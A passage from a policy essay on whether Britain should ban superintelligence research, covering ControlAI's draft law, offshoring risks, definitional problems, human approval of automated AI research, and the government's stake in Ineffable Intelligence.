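Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies as obstacles to an agreement. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there could cover nearly all the leading developers. Having both countries at the table will also make it hard to get more than a statement of good intentions.

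### Would a British ban only move the work abroad?

Under ControlAI's draft, work done wholly outside the United Kingdom would not be an offence. A company could therefore move its researchers to California and continue their work. DeepMind is the obvious candidate, since its owner is already based there.

In an invented example, Britain hosts 5 per cent of the world's research towards superintelligence, and a ban drives 80 per cent of it abroad. The research that actually stops is

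5% × 20% = 1%

of the world total. That is a small gain for the loss of so many researchers. Now suppose that Britain's example also raises the chance of a treaty by 2 percentage points, and that the treaty would halve the world's research. On average that removes about another 1 per cent, so the symbolic effect would be as large as the direct one. The case for a national ban therefore depends heavily on whether other countries would follow.

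ControlAI appears to recognise this, since its draft requires the Home Secretary to seek a treaty and to hold an international meeting of ministers twice a year. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a similar ban, with prison sentences of up to 20 years (Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*). If the United States passed such a law, DeepMind could not avoid a British ban by moving to California.

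Until then, a ban could make Britain less safe in one respect, because it could push research to places such as California, where ministers cannot pass laws to inspect laboratories. An inspection law with a power to halt dangerous work might keep more research under British supervision than an immediate ban would. A strict enough inspection law could still drive companies away, but they are more likely to accept inspectors than the threat of life imprisonment.

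### A ban without an agreed definition

The lack of an agreed definition is a smaller obstacle than it seems. Courts do not need an exact list of dangerous manoeuvres to judge whether driving is dangerous, because they ask what a competent and careful driver would do. ControlAI takes the same approach by asking whether an expert would see a meaningful improvement in a skill such as hacking.

But judges and juries have experience of driving, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* finds no consensus among experts on which warning signs should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. It predicts that self-improvement will build up gradually, through improvements to models, tools and the ways they are connected, so there may be no clear point at which a court could say that a company had crossed the legal threshold.

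Skills are a particular problem because useful and dangerous ones overlap. A model that gets better at repairing software usually gets better at attacking it too. The two government pilots that found and fixed over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities depended on that kind of ability. If the test for an offence is whether a model has become better at hacking, a developer in London could commit one by improving a coding assistant without enough precautions.

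Automated AI research is easier to define than superintelligence. An inspector can check a company's records to see whether a person approved the goals and methods of each main stage. Companies could employ someone to approve everything without reading it, so the law would need a standard for what counts as a meaningful decision. Still, the government can write, test and enforce a requirement for human approval today, without agreement on what superintelligence is. The requirement also deals directly with the process that worried AISI.

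### Influence with or without a laboratory

Supporters of domestic research say other countries will listen to Britain on safety only if it builds advanced AI itself. AISI is evidence against the strong version of this claim. It grew out of a 2023 meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star. It has not trained a frontier model of its own, but it has since tested those companies' models and given the prime minister a warning he can take to the G20.

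Britain's expertise did not protect its access to those models, however. On 12 June 2026 the American commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*). Within hours the suspension covered users everywhere. The US Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) describes 18 days of private negotiation, during which a group of trusted partners regained Mythos 5 on 26 June. Everyone else waited until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. An allied government had caused a much more serious interruption than Sora's late arrival in Britain.

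A British laboratory of the same quality would have helped during those 18 days. It would also give Britain something to offer in negotiations, because a country that can build a dangerous system can promise to stop if others do. A laboratory well behind the leaders would give Britain much less to offer, because it would have to catch up before a promise to stop had any value. An expensive effort to catch up would also add to the pressure feared by people who object to describing AI development as a race.

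Britain already has some of this leverage, because its law applies to what DeepMind's researchers do in London. Powers to inspect that work would give ministers more influence than a new public laboratory could for years, provided Google did not move the work abroad. Good evidence from AISI, and a willingness to share it, would probably do more to persuade other governments than owning a model.

### Warning about superintelligence while investing in it

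The government also holds its small stake in Ineffable Intelligence, whose stated mission is to make "first contact with superintelligence". That investment may be consistent with Burnham's warning. He objects to AI that people cannot control, and a minister could argue that it is better for Silver's company to develop its ideas in London, with the state as a shareholder, than somewhere with less interest in safety.

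That defence works only if being a shareholder gives the state some influence over safety, but ministers have announced no board seat or right to test. If Parliament passed ControlAI's draft, the investment could also count against the government in court, because the draft applies to the Crown and lets a court consider funding decisions when it asks who influenced a project. Whether Ineffable's work was illegal would depend on what its systems could do and how far it automated its research.

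Ministers could be consistent without selling the shares. Burnham wants independent experts to check developers, perhaps from inside their laboratories, and the Sovereign AI Fund could make those checks a condition of every new investment in advanced AI. Ineffable already has its money, so the government could offer it more computing time or public contracts in return for giving AISI access. Neither step requires a new law or G20 agreement.
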